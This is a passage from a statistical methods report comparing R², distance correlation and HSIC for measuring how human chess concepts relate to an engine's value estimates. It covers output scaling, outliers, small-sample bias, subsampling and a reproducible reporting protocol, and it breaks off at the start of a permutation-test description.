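When all three scores are high, V usually rises or falls with C over most of its range, as it does for "won position", which scores between 0.75 and 0.79 on every measure. The relation may still be curved, and it may also be true by definition. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (Gupta and De, 2026) gives the example of revenue, which equals average price times volume, so price is bound to look important. In a controlled test, removing such pairs raised the share of real relations at the top of the paper's ranking from a third to 100%. The chess equivalent would be relating Stockfish's total evaluation to its material term, which is part of that total.

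A low R² with a high dCor² or HSIC often means that, as C increases, the average of V rises and then falls, or only the spread of V changes. A scatter plot with a running average and a band containing, for example, the middle 80% of V will usually show which. If the band widens on both sides of a flat average, separate plots for positions with White to move and positions with Black to move can show whether C and V are measured from different perspectives.

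Extreme concept scores can also push R² far below dCor² when the relation is linear. Suppose C and V are standard normal with a correlation of 0.7, so that R² is 0.49 and dCor² is 0.42. Now let 0.1% of positions have a concept score of 100 and an average V. R² falls to 0.04, because these positions multiply the variance of C by eleven without adding to the covariance. dCor² falls only to about 0.40.

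A few positions with extreme values can also create a high R². If 99.9% of positions have independent standard normal values and the other 0.1% have a value of 50 on both variables, R² is 0.51, dCor² is 0.02, and HSIC with a bandwidth of 1 is below 0.0001. HSIC is so low because its Gaussian kernel limits the influence of distant points. The high and low values are both correct, since the variables are dependent but only because of one position in a thousand.

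A narrow bandwidth can lower HSIC even when there are no extreme positions. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, R² is 0.81. HSIC is 0.70 with bandwidths of one standard deviation, but only 0.12 with bandwidths of a tenth of a standard deviation. With a narrow kernel, HSIC is high only if positions with almost the same C also have almost the same V, and the noise in V prevents that. A bandwidth that is too wide doesn't cause this gap between R² and HSIC, because normalised HSIC then approaches R².

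HSIC can exceed dCor² when V changes over short distances in C. Suppose that V, measured from White's side, is 0.1 when White is to move and −0.1 when Black is, and that C is the number of half-moves played, from 0 to 79. C determines V completely, but R² and dCor² are both below 0.001. HSIC is 0.11 if the bandwidth for C is well below one half-move, but close to 0 with the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to about 23. A plot of V averaged in bins of C shows the alternation if each bin covers one half-move, but not if it covers ten. Someone who sees the alternation can then replace C with a better concept, whose turn it is.

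### Why the gap between two scores doesn't measure nonlinearity

Distance correlation and R² differ even when the relation is perfectly linear, as the first row of the table below shows. Subtracting R² from distance correlation therefore does not isolate the nonlinear part of a relation. HSIC with a bandwidth of one standard deviation gives a third value, 0.15, for the same linear relation.

| Relation | R² | dCor | dCor² | dCor − R² | dCor² − R² |
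|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal, correlation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Y = X³, X uniform on (−1, 1) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| "Won position" and V | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The first difference is larger for the straight line than for the cubic, so it is a poor measure of nonlinearity. Squaring dCor doesn't solve the problem, because the difference is then larger for "won position" than for the cubic, even though a concept with only two values can't have a curved relation to the average of V.

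*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes a related argument in comparing ratings of the same material by language models and by people. It uses distance correlation, arguing that a linear measure would systematically underestimate how closely the raters correspond. That is a good reason to look beyond Pearson correlation when the relation may be curved, but distance correlation isn't always higher. For normal variables, it is slightly lower than the absolute Pearson correlation.

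### Comparing a line with a flexible regression

A sounder way to measure curvature is to fit a line and a flexible regression to the same training positions and compare their R² on the same held-out positions. The difference is the extra share of V's variance that the curve accounts for. With plenty of data, the difference is 0 for a linear relation, 0.16 for the cubic and 1 for Y = X² with X uniform on (−1, 1). With little data, the difference can be negative, which means the flexible regression has fitted noise.

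This comparison covers only the average of V. To check whether the spread of V changes with C, the researcher can square the flexible regression's errors and regress the squares on C. In the small example, the average of V is 0 at both levels of C, so the squared errors are V², which equals C. The flexible regression has an R² of 0, and the regression of squared errors has an R² of 1.

When V is bounded between −1 and 1, a change in its average can force a change in its spread. If the average of V at some level of C is m, its variance there can't exceed 1 − m². A concept that raises the average from 0 to 0.9 lowers the highest possible variance from 1 to 0.19. A change in spread is therefore most informative when the average stays the same.

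HSIC can make the same distinction if the researcher changes only the kernel for V. With a linear kernel for V and a Gaussian one for C, the true HSIC is 0 exactly when the average of V is the same at every level of C. "Decisive position" then scores 0, compared with 0.26 when V has a Gaussian kernel. Chun and colleagues used a linear kernel for image patches and a Gaussian one for the state of the simulation, so their score would miss any dependence in which the state changes only the spread of the image features. Readers therefore need to know both kernels before they can treat a paper's HSIC as a measure of every kind of dependence.

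### The scale of the output

AlphaZero's V lies between −1 and 1, but many chess engines report evaluations in pawns. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), for example, uses Stockfish 16 evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An increasing function can convert such evaluations into winning probabilities. The conversion keeps positions in the same order but changes the distances between their values, and all three measures depend on those distances.

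Suppose five equally common positions have evaluations of −8, −1, 0, 1 and 8 pawns, and tanh(e/2) converts an evaluation of e pawns to a scale from −1 to 1. The converted values are about −1, −0.46, 0, 0.46 and 1. The concept "any advantage" is present in the two positions with positive evaluations, and "large advantage" is present only at 8 pawns. HSIC's bandwidth for the output is the median distance between output values. Adding one to the converted values and halving the result would give winning probabilities, and the scores would be the same if the bandwidth were halved too.

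| Measure | Concept | Pawns | Converted | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | large advantage | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| R² | any advantage | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| dCor² | large advantage | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| dCor² | any advantage | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HSIC | large advantage | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| HSIC | any advantage | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

All three measures rank "large advantage" first on the pawn scale and "any advantage" first after the conversion. The step from 1 pawn to 8 covers 44% of the range between the lowest and highest evaluations on the pawn scale (7 of 16 pawns), but 27% on the converted scale (0.54 of 2). So even when the three measures agree on a ranking of concepts, that ranking can depend on the choice of scale.

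A converted scale is better for studying the game result a model predicts, since a winning advantage of eight pawns counts the same as one of five. Pawns are better for studying how the engine adds up its terms. Comparing AlphaZero's V with Stockfish's centipawns would mix the two scales, and a concept could appear to matter more in one system only because the units differ.

### Ranks as a remedy

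Replacing each evaluation with its rank, from lowest to highest, removes the problem because any increasing conversion leaves the ranks unchanged, so the table needs only one column for them. R² computed on the ranks of both variables is the square of Spearman's rank correlation. If C is continuous, ranking it too stops the scores from depending on how the concept was scaled. Ranking doesn't affect a concept with only two values.

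Ranks also make bandwidths easier to compare. The ranks of any continuous variable are evenly spaced, so in a large sample the median heuristic sets the bandwidth to about 29% of their range.

Ranks, however, discard the size of differences. If 90% of a model's evaluations lie within a tenth of a pawn of 0, ranking spreads them over 90% of the scale. Differences that no player would care about then dominate the score, while the step from a small advantage to a winning one shrinks to almost nothing. A regression on ranks also doesn't give a coefficient in pawns or expected results. Nor do ranks help R² detect relations that aren't monotone. The concept "decisive position" still scores 0, because ranking leaves the lost, drawn and won positions equally spaced.

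### Outliers and heavy tails

Several papers had claimed that distance correlation is naturally resistant to outliers. Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024) tested this claim mathematically in *Is Distance Correlation Robust?* and found it partly true. They use "dCor" for the version without the square root, so their results apply to what this report calls dCor².

The influence function gives the effect on an estimate of placing a tiny share of the data at some point, relative to the size of that share. For distance correlation with plain distances, this effect is bounded no matter how far away the point is. The breakdown value is the smallest share of the data that has to be replaced to make the estimate useless. For distance correlation it is effectively zero, because replacing one data point can be enough.

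The two results are compatible because an outlier's effect depends on both its distance and the sample size. In a sample of n positions, an outlier at distance s adds about 4s²/n² to a variable's squared distance covariance with itself. This contribution shrinks quickly as n grows with s fixed, but increases without limit as s grows with n fixed. If the outlier is extreme enough on both variables, it dominates every term and brings dCor² close to 1, even if the variables are otherwise independent. Raising distances to a power below 1 weakens the effect of distant points but doesn't prevent the breakdown.

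*Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) reports that a single outlier among 100,000 points can bring the distance correlation of independent variables close to 1, or that of perfectly dependent variables close to 0. With 100,000 normally distributed points, the formula implies that the outlier would have to be about 32,000 standard deviations out on both variables to raise dCor² to 0.5, and about 490 to raise R² to 0.5. Ordinary measurements don't lie that far out, but arbitrary codes can, such as the enormous evaluations a program might record for forced mates.

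When V is bounded, only the concept score C can be extreme, and a single outlier in C hides dependence instead of creating it. As the outlier moves away, the distances between the other concept scores become negligible by comparison, and C behaves as if the concept were present in just one position. R² and dCor² then fall to roughly the order of 1/n, however strongly V and C are related in the other positions.

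Leyder and colleagues found cases of both kinds in data on 38 leukaemia patients, where they compared the activity levels of 7,129 genes with which of two types of the disease each patient had. For one gene, a single patient with an extreme value lowered dCor² to 0.055, which was not significant, while a robust version gave a significant score of 0.175. For another gene, four patients with extreme values all had the same type of leukaemia, and dCor² was 0.318 and highly significant. The robust version was below 0.05, and the ordinary score was also low and not significant once the four patients were removed.

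Leyder and colleagues' robust version of distance correlation transforms each variable before computing distances. It subtracts the median, divides by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect, and places each value on a curve made of two loops in a plane. As values become more extreme, their points on the curve move away from the centre and then back towards it. Different values always get different points, so a true score of 0 still means independence. In simulations with 500 normal data points, Leyder and colleagues replaced a growing share of the points with a cluster of outliers. The ordinary score changed most, the score on ranks changed less, and the score with the loop transformation barely changed.

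A robust score isn't necessarily better, because the extreme positions may be where the concept matters. Leyder and colleagues note that the extreme gene measurements may well be correct, and recommend comparing the ordinary and robust scores to see whether the dependence lies in the tails or the centre of the data. Hallin, La Vecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion of "Robust Distance Covariance"*, add that any such transformation trades efficiency for robustness, and that nobody has yet worked out how much efficiency this one loses. For a chess concept, a large gap between the two scores is a reason to check whether the few positions with the highest concept scores are real positions, errors or special codes.

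### Studies that report linear and nonlinear scores together

No published study appears to report R², HSIC and distance correlation together for human concepts and an agent's value estimates. The most useful comparison of linear and nonlinear scores comes from a simpler task. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) trained five small neural networks, each with 96 hidden activations, to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. They used a separate method to summarise these activations with three learned factors, without giving it any concepts, and then compared the factors with properties of the number.

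Four of the properties were plausible steps in the task: divisibility by 2, 3 and 6, and the sum of the digits. Divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 served as negative controls, since the task doesn't require them. The nonlinear measure was the randomised dependence coefficient (RDC), which applies random nonlinear functions to the ranks of two variables and finds the highest correlation between combinations of the results. The table gives the score of the best-matching factor for each property, averaged over the five networks.

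| Property | Role | Pearson correlation | RDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| divisible by 2 | concept | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| divisible by 6 | concept | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| divisible by 3 | concept | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| sum of digits | concept | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| divisible by 5 | control | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| divisible by 7 | control | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| divisible by 11 | control | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Divisibility by 3 shows why a nonlinear measure can be worth computing. Its Pearson correlation is no higher than that of divisibility by 5, a control, so a purely linear study would have missed it, but its RDC is more than twice as high as the control's. The sum of the digits shows why controls matter. Its RDC of 0.16 might pass for a weak relation without a comparison, but divisibility by 5 reaches 0.14. Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks might sometimes rely on divisibility by 5 as part of a shortcut, so this control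 may itself be relevant.

They also compared a linear regression with a small neural network. Across the concepts, R² was 0.26 with the linear regression and 0.59 with the network. For the controls, it was 0.002 and 0.027. The network raised R² by 0.33 for the concepts and only about 0.025 for the controls. This is the comparison of a line with a flexible regression described above, and it gives stronger evidence of curvature than the gap between Pearson correlation and RDC.

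Saulus and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect curved relations, because their method can recover a factor only up to an arbitrary one-to-one transformation when the underlying mechanisms are nonlinear. They checked this on simulated systems with known factors. With nonlinear mechanisms, the average Pearson correlation between learned and true factors was 0.63, while RDC was 0.79 with 64 variables and 0.70 with 16. A low linear score could therefore come from a correct factor expressed on a nonlinear scale, as when a chess position is evaluated in pawns rather than as a probability of winning.

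The study relates concepts to internal factors rather than to a value estimate, but the same kind of control works for both. A chess researcher could score a property with no bearing on play, such as whether a game's number in the database is even, using the same positions and settings as for the real concepts. This gives each measure its own baseline, and comparing a concept's score with that baseline is more useful than comparing an R² with a dCor².

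Gupta and De instead average the scores. Their method applies eleven techniques, including linear regression and distance correlation, rescales each result to lie between 0 and 1, and ranks possible causes by the mean. They acknowledge that the techniques measure different things, and report that a single well-chosen technique sometimes did better than the average. They defend averaging on the grounds that no technique was best in every test. Averaging may be reasonable for deciding which of many variables to examine first, but the mean doesn't show whether the techniques disagreed. "Decisive position", with an R² of 0 and a dCor² of 0.32, would get an average of 0.16, the same as a concept with a weak linear relation to V.

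## How do subsampling and repeated runs affect the scores?

Researchers often compute HSIC or distance correlation on random subsamples of a few hundred inputs and report the average over many runs. Averaging makes the score steadier, but it can't remove an error that every run shares, such as the tendency of small samples to make unrelated variables look related.

### Why researchers subsample

R² for a single concept needs only one pass through the data. A program keeps running totals of C, V, C², V² and CV, which give the two variances and the covariance for any number of positions. The standard formulas for HSIC and distance correlation use two matrices that compare every position with every other. With 100,000 positions, each matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up 80 GB at the usual 8 bytes per number. With a subsample of 500 positions, each matrix takes up only 2 MB.

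Computing time grows in the same way. *Beyond Trees* (2018) reports that the time to compute HSIC is proportional to n², so twice as many positions take four times as long. Duda, Bracha and Przybysz (2025), in *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test*, say it is proportional to n^2.37, because they assume that HSIC requires multiplying two n × n matrices. Their estimate is too high, because a program can instead centre both matrices and multiply them entry by entry, which takes about n² steps.

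### Why small samples score too high

Duda and colleagues explain the bias with a simple case. Suppose n measurements have a true mean of μ and a variance of σ². The square of their average has an expected value of μ² + σ²/n, which exceeds μ² because chance deviations in either direction add to the square on average. HSIC and dCov² are sums of squared covariances, so each term contributes an excess of this kind. R² contains only one squared covariance, so its bias is smaller.

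If C and V are independent, a straight line has an expected R² of 1/(n − 1) on the data used to fit it. The expected dCov² is about E|V − V′| × E|C − C′|/n. Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution are 2/√π apart on average, so if C and V are both standard normal, the expected dCov² is about (4/π)/n, or 1.27/n. Dividing this by 0.401, the true dCov² of a standard normal variable with itself, gives an expected dCor² of about 3.2/n. The same calculation for normalised HSIC with bandwidths of one standard deviation gives 2.4/n.

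| Sample size n | R² | Normalised HSIC | dCor² | Square root of dCor² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

All the true scores in this table are 0. A thousand runs on 500 positions each would still give an average dCor close to 0.08, and more runs would only estimate this wrong value more precisely. For comparison, two normal variables with a correlation of 0.1 have a true dCor of 0.09.

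The size of the bias also depends on the variables and the kernel. With bandwidths of a tenth of a standard deviation, normalised HSIC has a bias of about 20/n, or 0.04 at n = 500, because a narrow kernel gives noticeable weight to many more features. For a yes-or-no concept and a normal V, the bias of dCor² is only about 1.8/n. Because the bias shrinks as n grows, a ranking of concepts can be wrong when their samples differ in size. For example, when all the variables are normal, an unrelated concept with labels for 200 positions has an expected dCor² of about 0.016, compared with about 0.0006 for one with labels for 5,000.

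*Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) trains a network by raising HSIC and says the bias of the standard HSIC estimator is not a concern for that purpose. This is reasonable when only changes in the score matter, but determining whether a concept scores 0.01 or 0 requires correcting the bias.

### Corrected estimators and negative scores

Part of the problem is that the standard formulas compare each position with itself. A position is always identical to itself in both C and V, which looks like agreement between the two variables. Song and colleagues set the diagonals of the similarity matrices K and L to zero and adjust the divisors:

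unbiased HSIC = [tr(KL) + ΣK × ΣL/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) × Σᵢ KᵢLᵢ] / (n(n − 3)).

Here ΣK is the sum of all entries of K, and Kᵢ is the sum of its i-th row. The three terms in the brackets estimate the three averages in the definition of HSIC, using only comparisons between different positions. Song and colleagues prove that the expected value of this estimate equals the true HSIC. The estimate needs at least four positions and takes no more computation than the standard version.

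Székely and Rizzo (2014), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, correct the bias in distance covariance by changing the double centring. They divide the row and column sums by n − 2 instead of n, divide the total by (n − 1)(n − 2) instead of n², and set the diagonal to zero. Multiplying matching entries of the two centred tables, adding up the products and dividing by n(n − 3) gives an unbiased estimate of dCov². Dividing this estimate by the geometric mean of each variable's corrected dCov² with itself gives the bias-corrected dCor², which is still not exactly unbiased.

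Four positions are enough to illustrate the correction. Suppose two are won (V = 1), two are lost (V = −1), and a concept is present in two of the four, chosen at random. There are six ways to choose the two positions that contain the concept.

| Where the concept is present | Ways | Standard dCor² | Corrected dCor² |
|---|---|---|---|
| both wins or both losses | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| one win and one loss | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |
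| average over all six | | 0.33 | 0 |

Standard dCor² averages 0.33 for a random choice, even though such a choice has no real connection with V. R² gives the same scores here because both variables have only two values, and the average of 0.33 equals 1/(n − 1). The corrected score averages 0 because its negative values offset its positive ones.

A negative score means that the sample shows less dependence than unrelated variables show on average, not that V falls as C rises. Replacing negative scores with 0 would bring the average in this example back to 0.33. Negative numbers also have no real square root, so it is better to average and report corrected dCor² than to convert each run to dCor.

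R² also has a correction, adjusted R², which is 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − 2) for a line fitted to one concept. In the example it also gives 1 and −0.5. Held-out R² tends to be too low, whereas ordinary R² tends to be too high. For unrelated variables, the expected value of held-out R² is about −2/n, where n is the number of training positions.

### What varies between runs

A paper may report a mean and a standard deviation "over 20 runs", but readers can learn little from these numbers unless they know what changed between runs. Most commonly, each run draws a different subsample of positions, and the standard deviation reflects how much the score depends on which positions were drawn.

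The bandwidth may also change between runs. If a program applies the median heuristic to every subsample, each run computes HSIC with slightly different kernels. In the small example, "decisive position" has a normalised HSIC of 0.264 at a bandwidth of 1 for V. On the same data, narrowing that bandwidth by 5% raises the score to 0.290, and widening it by 5% lowers the score to 0.240. Computing the bandwidth once from all the data and keeping it fixed removes this source of variation.

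When the concept score comes from a probe, it can also depend on the random seed used to train the probe, because two probes trained from different starting points can give the same position different scores. Repeating the HSIC calculation with one trained probe doesn't show this variation, so the researcher has to train the probe again with a different seed to measure it.

The last source is the model itself, since two models with the same design and training data can relate a concept to V differently if they start from different random weights. Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 0.03 between models and 0.02 between subsamples. Averaging over 100 independent subsamples for one model reduces the standard deviation from subsampling to 0.002 but leaves the one between models at 0.03. The average is then a precise estimate of that model's score but still a poor guide to what a newly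 trained model would score.

Chun and colleagues measured how much image patches reveal about a simulated environment. They computed normalised HSIC with the standard biased formula on batches of 128 observations, set the bandwidth for the environment's state with the median heuristic, and averaged over 20 random selections of patches. Averaging makes the score depend less on which patches were dropped, but it doesn't remove the bias from using batches of 128. That bias could be well above the 2.4/n for two single normal variables, because both the patches and the state have thousands of components.

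In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used HSIC to test whether a network had seen a given set of images during training. They split the set into two random halves and measured the dependence between the network's activations on the two halves. They varied the size of the set and trained five networks with different seeds for every combination of dataset and architecture. For a small network and photographs of house numbers, with 5% of the training data withheld, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.62 with sets of 400 images to 0.74 with 1,000 and 0.83 with 2,000. These results show that conclusions from a few hundred observations can be unreliable, although the task was to classify sets of images rather than to estimate HSIC itself.

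### Overlapping subsamples and the standard error

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would have across many new datasets of the same size. The spread of scores across subsamples of one dataset doesn't measure this directly, because the subsamples share positions.

For 10,000 independent positions from the small example, the dCor² of "decisive position" has a standard error of 0.0040 around its true value of 0.316. Across many random subsamples of 500 of these positions, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.018. With subsamples of 9,000 it is only 0.0013, because any two subsamples share most of their positions. These standard deviations must be rescaled to give the standard error of the full-data score. If a score's standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of positions, the scaling factor is √(m/(N − m)) for subsamples of m positions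 from a dataset of N.

A more serious mistake is to divide the spread by the square root of the number of runs, as if every run had used new data. With 1,000 subsamples of 500 positions, this gives 0.018/√1,000, or about 0.0006, which is seven times too small. A million runs would give a figure close to zero, even though the dataset still contains only 10,000 positions.

Averaging over subsamples also cannot improve on a single calculation with all the data. Song and colleagues show that unbiased HSIC can be written as an average over every set of four different positions. A subsample contributes only the sets that lie entirely within it. Averaging over all possible subsamples of a given size would count each set equally often and give exactly the unbiased HSIC of the full dataset. More runs bring the average closer to that value but do not reduce the value's own error. With the standard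 estimator, the average instead approaches a value with the bias of the small samples, which is larger than that of the full dataset.

Bootstrap samples draw n positions with replacement, so they contain duplicates. Two copies of one position have identical values in both C and V, which raises HSIC and distance correlation even if the program uses a corrected formula.

### One large sample or many small ones

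Disjoint subsamples share no positions, so their scores are independent if the positions are independent. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) uses this in its block estimator, which divides the data into equal blocks, computes an unbiased estimate of HSIC on each and averages the estimates. The table compares three ways of using 10,000 positions.

| Design | Standard dCor², unrelated variables | SD of average corrected dCor², unrelated variables | SD of average dCor², "decisive position" |
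|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample of 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00014 | 0.0040 |
| 20 blocks of 500 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.0040 |
| 100 blocks of 100 | 0.03 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |

The unrelated variables are normal, and "SD" is the standard deviation over repeated collections of data. For "decisive position", where C and V are clearly dependent, splitting the data into blocks makes almost no difference to the precision. The variance of a score from a block of B positions is proportional to 1/B, and averaging over n/B blocks divides it by n/B, so the variance of the average is proportional to 1/n for any block size.

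When the variables are independent, the variance of a single score shrinks with 1/B² instead. Averaging over blocks then gives a variance proportional to 1/(nB), compared with 1/n² for the full sample. With 20 blocks, the standard deviation is about 4.5 (√20) times as large as for the full sample. Splitting the data therefore reduces precision most when a researcher is trying to tell a very weak relation from none.

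Using blocks still reduces computation, since twenty blocks of 500 need 5 million comparisons and the full sample needs 100 million. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* uses blocks because the average over many of them is approximately normally distributed whether or not the variables are dependent, whereas unbiased HSIC on the full sample is approximately normal only under dependence. A normal distribution simplifies later calculations, which can be worth some loss of precision.

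### Splitting the budget for concept activation vectors

Researchers who work with concept activation vectors (CAVs) have studied a similar choice. A CAV is a direction in a network's internal activations that separates examples of a concept, such as striped patterns, from randomly chosen examples. The TCAV (testing with CAVs) score is the share of images of one class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the CAV would raise the network's score for that class.

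Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under certain conditions the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their results on images, tables and text were broadly consistent with this, although for one image network the variance rose until N reached about 200 before it began to fall. But the variance of the TCAV score soon stopped falling. They attribute this to borderline images, for which a step along the CAV has almost no effect, so a tiny change in the CAV can change whether they count toward the score. They therefore recommend several runs of modest size for a stable TCAV score, and larger runs only when the CAV itself has to be stable.

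Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with splitting the budget, because a CAV from a small run is noisier and the extra noise biases the average. Suppose that, with the full budget, an image's true sensitivity to the concept is two standard errors above zero. Under their model, the estimated sensitivity is then positive with a probability of 97.7%. Splitting the budget into 16 parts makes each standard error four times as large, and the probability in each run falls to 69%. The average of the 16 answers has a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the single answer, but its expected value is about 0.69, when the correct answer is 1.

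Wenkmann and Garreau looked only at variance, so they would not have seen this bias. Schnoor and colleagues propose estimating one CAV from the whole budget and replacing the yes-or-no answer with a smooth curve, so that an image with a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half. With one setting of the curve, the new score has the same expected value as the average over split runs and, in their model, about a third less variance. The guarantee assumes that the sensitivities are normally distributed with known variances.

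Small runs pull TCAV scores towards 0.5. They also bias standard HSIC and dCor², pushing them upwards when there is little or no dependence. The argument for many modest runs does not apply to R², HSIC or distance correlation, because it depends on a hard switch between yes and no. With fixed settings, these measures have no such switch, and their variance keeps falling as the sample grows. A researcher can reintroduce this problem by adding a cut-off, for example by reporting the share of runs in which a concept's dCor² exceeds 0.05. If the true score is close to 0.05, that share will stay near a half even with very large samples.

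### Rare concepts

A random subsample can miss a rare concept. If a concept is present in 1% of positions, 37% of subsamples of 100 positions contain no example of it. All three scores are then 0 divided by 0. Székely and Rizzo define distance correlation as 0 in this case, and a program that uses their definition will include these zeros in the average as if they were measurements. Their corrected version also fails if the concept is present in exactly one sampled position, because its table of centred distances is all zeros whenever at least n − 1 of the n observations are identical. At a frequency of 1%, 74% of subsamples of 100 therefore give no usable corrected score.

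Even when a sample includes examples of the concept, it may include too few for a precise estimate. A random sample of 1,000 positions would contain about 10 with the concept, and the difference between the average V with and without it would have a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations of V. Taking 500 positions with the concept and 500 without lowers the standard error to 0.06. This method, called stratified sampling, is easy to use when a function can score the concept for every position in a database.

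Balancing changes the true scores, so each position needs a weight to recover the score for ordinary games. This weight is its group's share of the database divided by its group's share of the sample. In this case the weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for positions with the concept and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for the others. R² uses weighted averages throughout. HSIC and distance correlation weight each pair of positions by the product of the two positions' weights, and they also use weighted averages for centring.

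Stratifying is harder when people have to label the concept, since nobody knows in advance which inputs contain it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of a concept in images. Labelling the whole dataset for a single neuron and concept, with three raters per image, would have cost about $600. They instead used importance sampling, which chooses some inputs more often than others and corrects for this with weights. An image recognition model first guessed whether each image contained the concept. The researchers then favoured images for which both this guess and the neuron's activation were far from average, since these contribute most to the correlation. They also gave every image at least a small chance of selection.

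Importance sampling reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. When Oikarinen and colleagues used only the neuron's activation to choose images, the reduction was smaller but still substantial. A chess researcher could similarly compute V for every position, which takes little compute, and ask a strong player to label mainly the positions where V is far from its average. This would work poorly for a concept that occurs mostly in balanced positions, so a rough automatic estimate of the concept would help.

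Labelling errors are especially harmful for rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13% among their raters. At that rate, if a concept is present in 1% of inputs and one rater labels each input, there will be about 15 false positives for every true positive. If the errors are unrelated to V, R² falls to about 5% of its true value. Oikarinen and colleagues combined several ratings of each image with a prior probability that the concept was present, which cut the number of ratings they needed by a further factor of about five.

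### Alternatives to subsampling

Distance correlation between two single variables doesn't require subsampling, because an exact algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for n positions. For 100,000 positions, that means a few million steps instead of 10 billion. The algorithm sorts the values of V and uses running totals to find the sum of distances from each position to all the others, then does the same for C. It also needs the sum of |V − V′| × |C − C′| over all pairs. Each product equals (V − V′)(C − C′) if the two positions are in the same order on both variables, and −(V − V′)(C − C′) if they are not. A sorting procedure can compute this sum without visiting every pair by tracking how many earlier positions fall into each case, along with the totals of their V, C and CV. The same sums also give the bias-corrected score.

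HSIC with a Gaussian kernel has no equally simple exact method, but rounding works well for single variables. Rounding V to the nearest 0.01 leaves at most 201 distinct values. The program counts how often each combination of V and C occurs and computes similarities only between distinct values, so the size of the matrices no longer depends on n. Rounding hardly affects the score if the bandwidth is much larger than 0.01.

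Random features also suit variables with many components. They replace the Gaussian kernel's infinite list of features with a short list of randomly chosen waves, and HSIC becomes the sum of the squared covariances between the waves for V and those for C. *Sensitivity Maps of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2016) reports that 30 features gave values fairly close to full HSIC with much less computation. That test used two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averaged ten repetitions, so a narrow bandwidth or a more complicated relation may need more features. The random choice of waves also adds variation between runs, but using the same waves for every concept keeps the comparison between concepts fair.

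The Nyström method chooses a few hundred landmark positions and represents every other position by its similarity to them. Like random features, it uses all the data but approximates the kernel. Incomplete sums keep the kernel exact but leave out most of the comparisons. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* describes a version that averages over randomly selected sets of four positions instead of all such sets. The estimate remains unbiased but has a higher variance, and the researcher can choose how many sets to include.

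Duda and colleagues propose replacing HSIC. They convert both variables to ranks, compute 16 averages that describe how features such as the mean and spread of one variable vary with those of the other, and add up their squares after subtracting the expected bias. After ranking, the computing time is proportional to n. In their example of 1,000 points from a slightly rotated distribution, a test based on these averages detected the dependence with much more certainty than HSIC did. They describe the paper as an early version with few benchmarks. Their score is also on a different scale from HSIC, so it can't replace an HSIC value in a comparison with other work.

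### A protocol with reproducible numbers

The following steps give numbers that another researcher can check. They apply to a database of 100,000 chess positions and a concept that a function can score.

1. Save the list of positions, with V and C for each, and use the same list for every concept. Positions from one game resemble each other, so take one position per game where possible.
2. Compute adjusted R² and bias-corrected dCor² on all the positions, using the sorting algorithm for dCor².
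3. Set the HSIC bandwidths once from the full data. The median distance over a million random pairs is accurate enough. Then compute HSIC on all the positions by rounding or with random features. If neither is practical, average the unbiased estimate over disjoint blocks of several thousand positions, and do the same for each variable's HSIC with itself before normalising.
4. Divide the data into 20 disjoint blocks of 5,000 and compute each score on every block with the same bandwidths. For a concept that clearly depends on V, the standard deviation of the block scores divided by √20 estimates the standard error of the full-data score. If several positions come from one game, keep them in the same block.
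5. If the concept is rare, stratify the sample and report the weights.
6. Retrain the probe, if there is one, with several seeds, and repeat the whole calculation for each independently trained model. List the scores separately instead of merging them into one standard deviation.

The published result should state the sample size, the estimator, whether distance correlation is squared, the kernels, the bandwidths as numbers, and any random seeds. For "decisive position" in the small example, an entry might read: "bias-corrected dCor² = 0.316, n = 100,000, standard error 0.0013 from 20 disjoint blocks of 5,000; one model". A permutation test can accompany a score close to zero.

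## When is a score evidence of any dependence at all?

Unrelated variables almost never score exactly 0 in a sample, so a small positive R², HSIC or distance correlation may be due to chance. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a score at least as high as the observed one.

### The permutation test

1. Compute the score on the real data.
2. Shuffle V among the positions and leave C in place. Both variables keep exactly the same values, and only the pairing changes.
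3. Compute the score again with the same estimator, kernels and bandwidths.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the number b of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data.

The p-value is then

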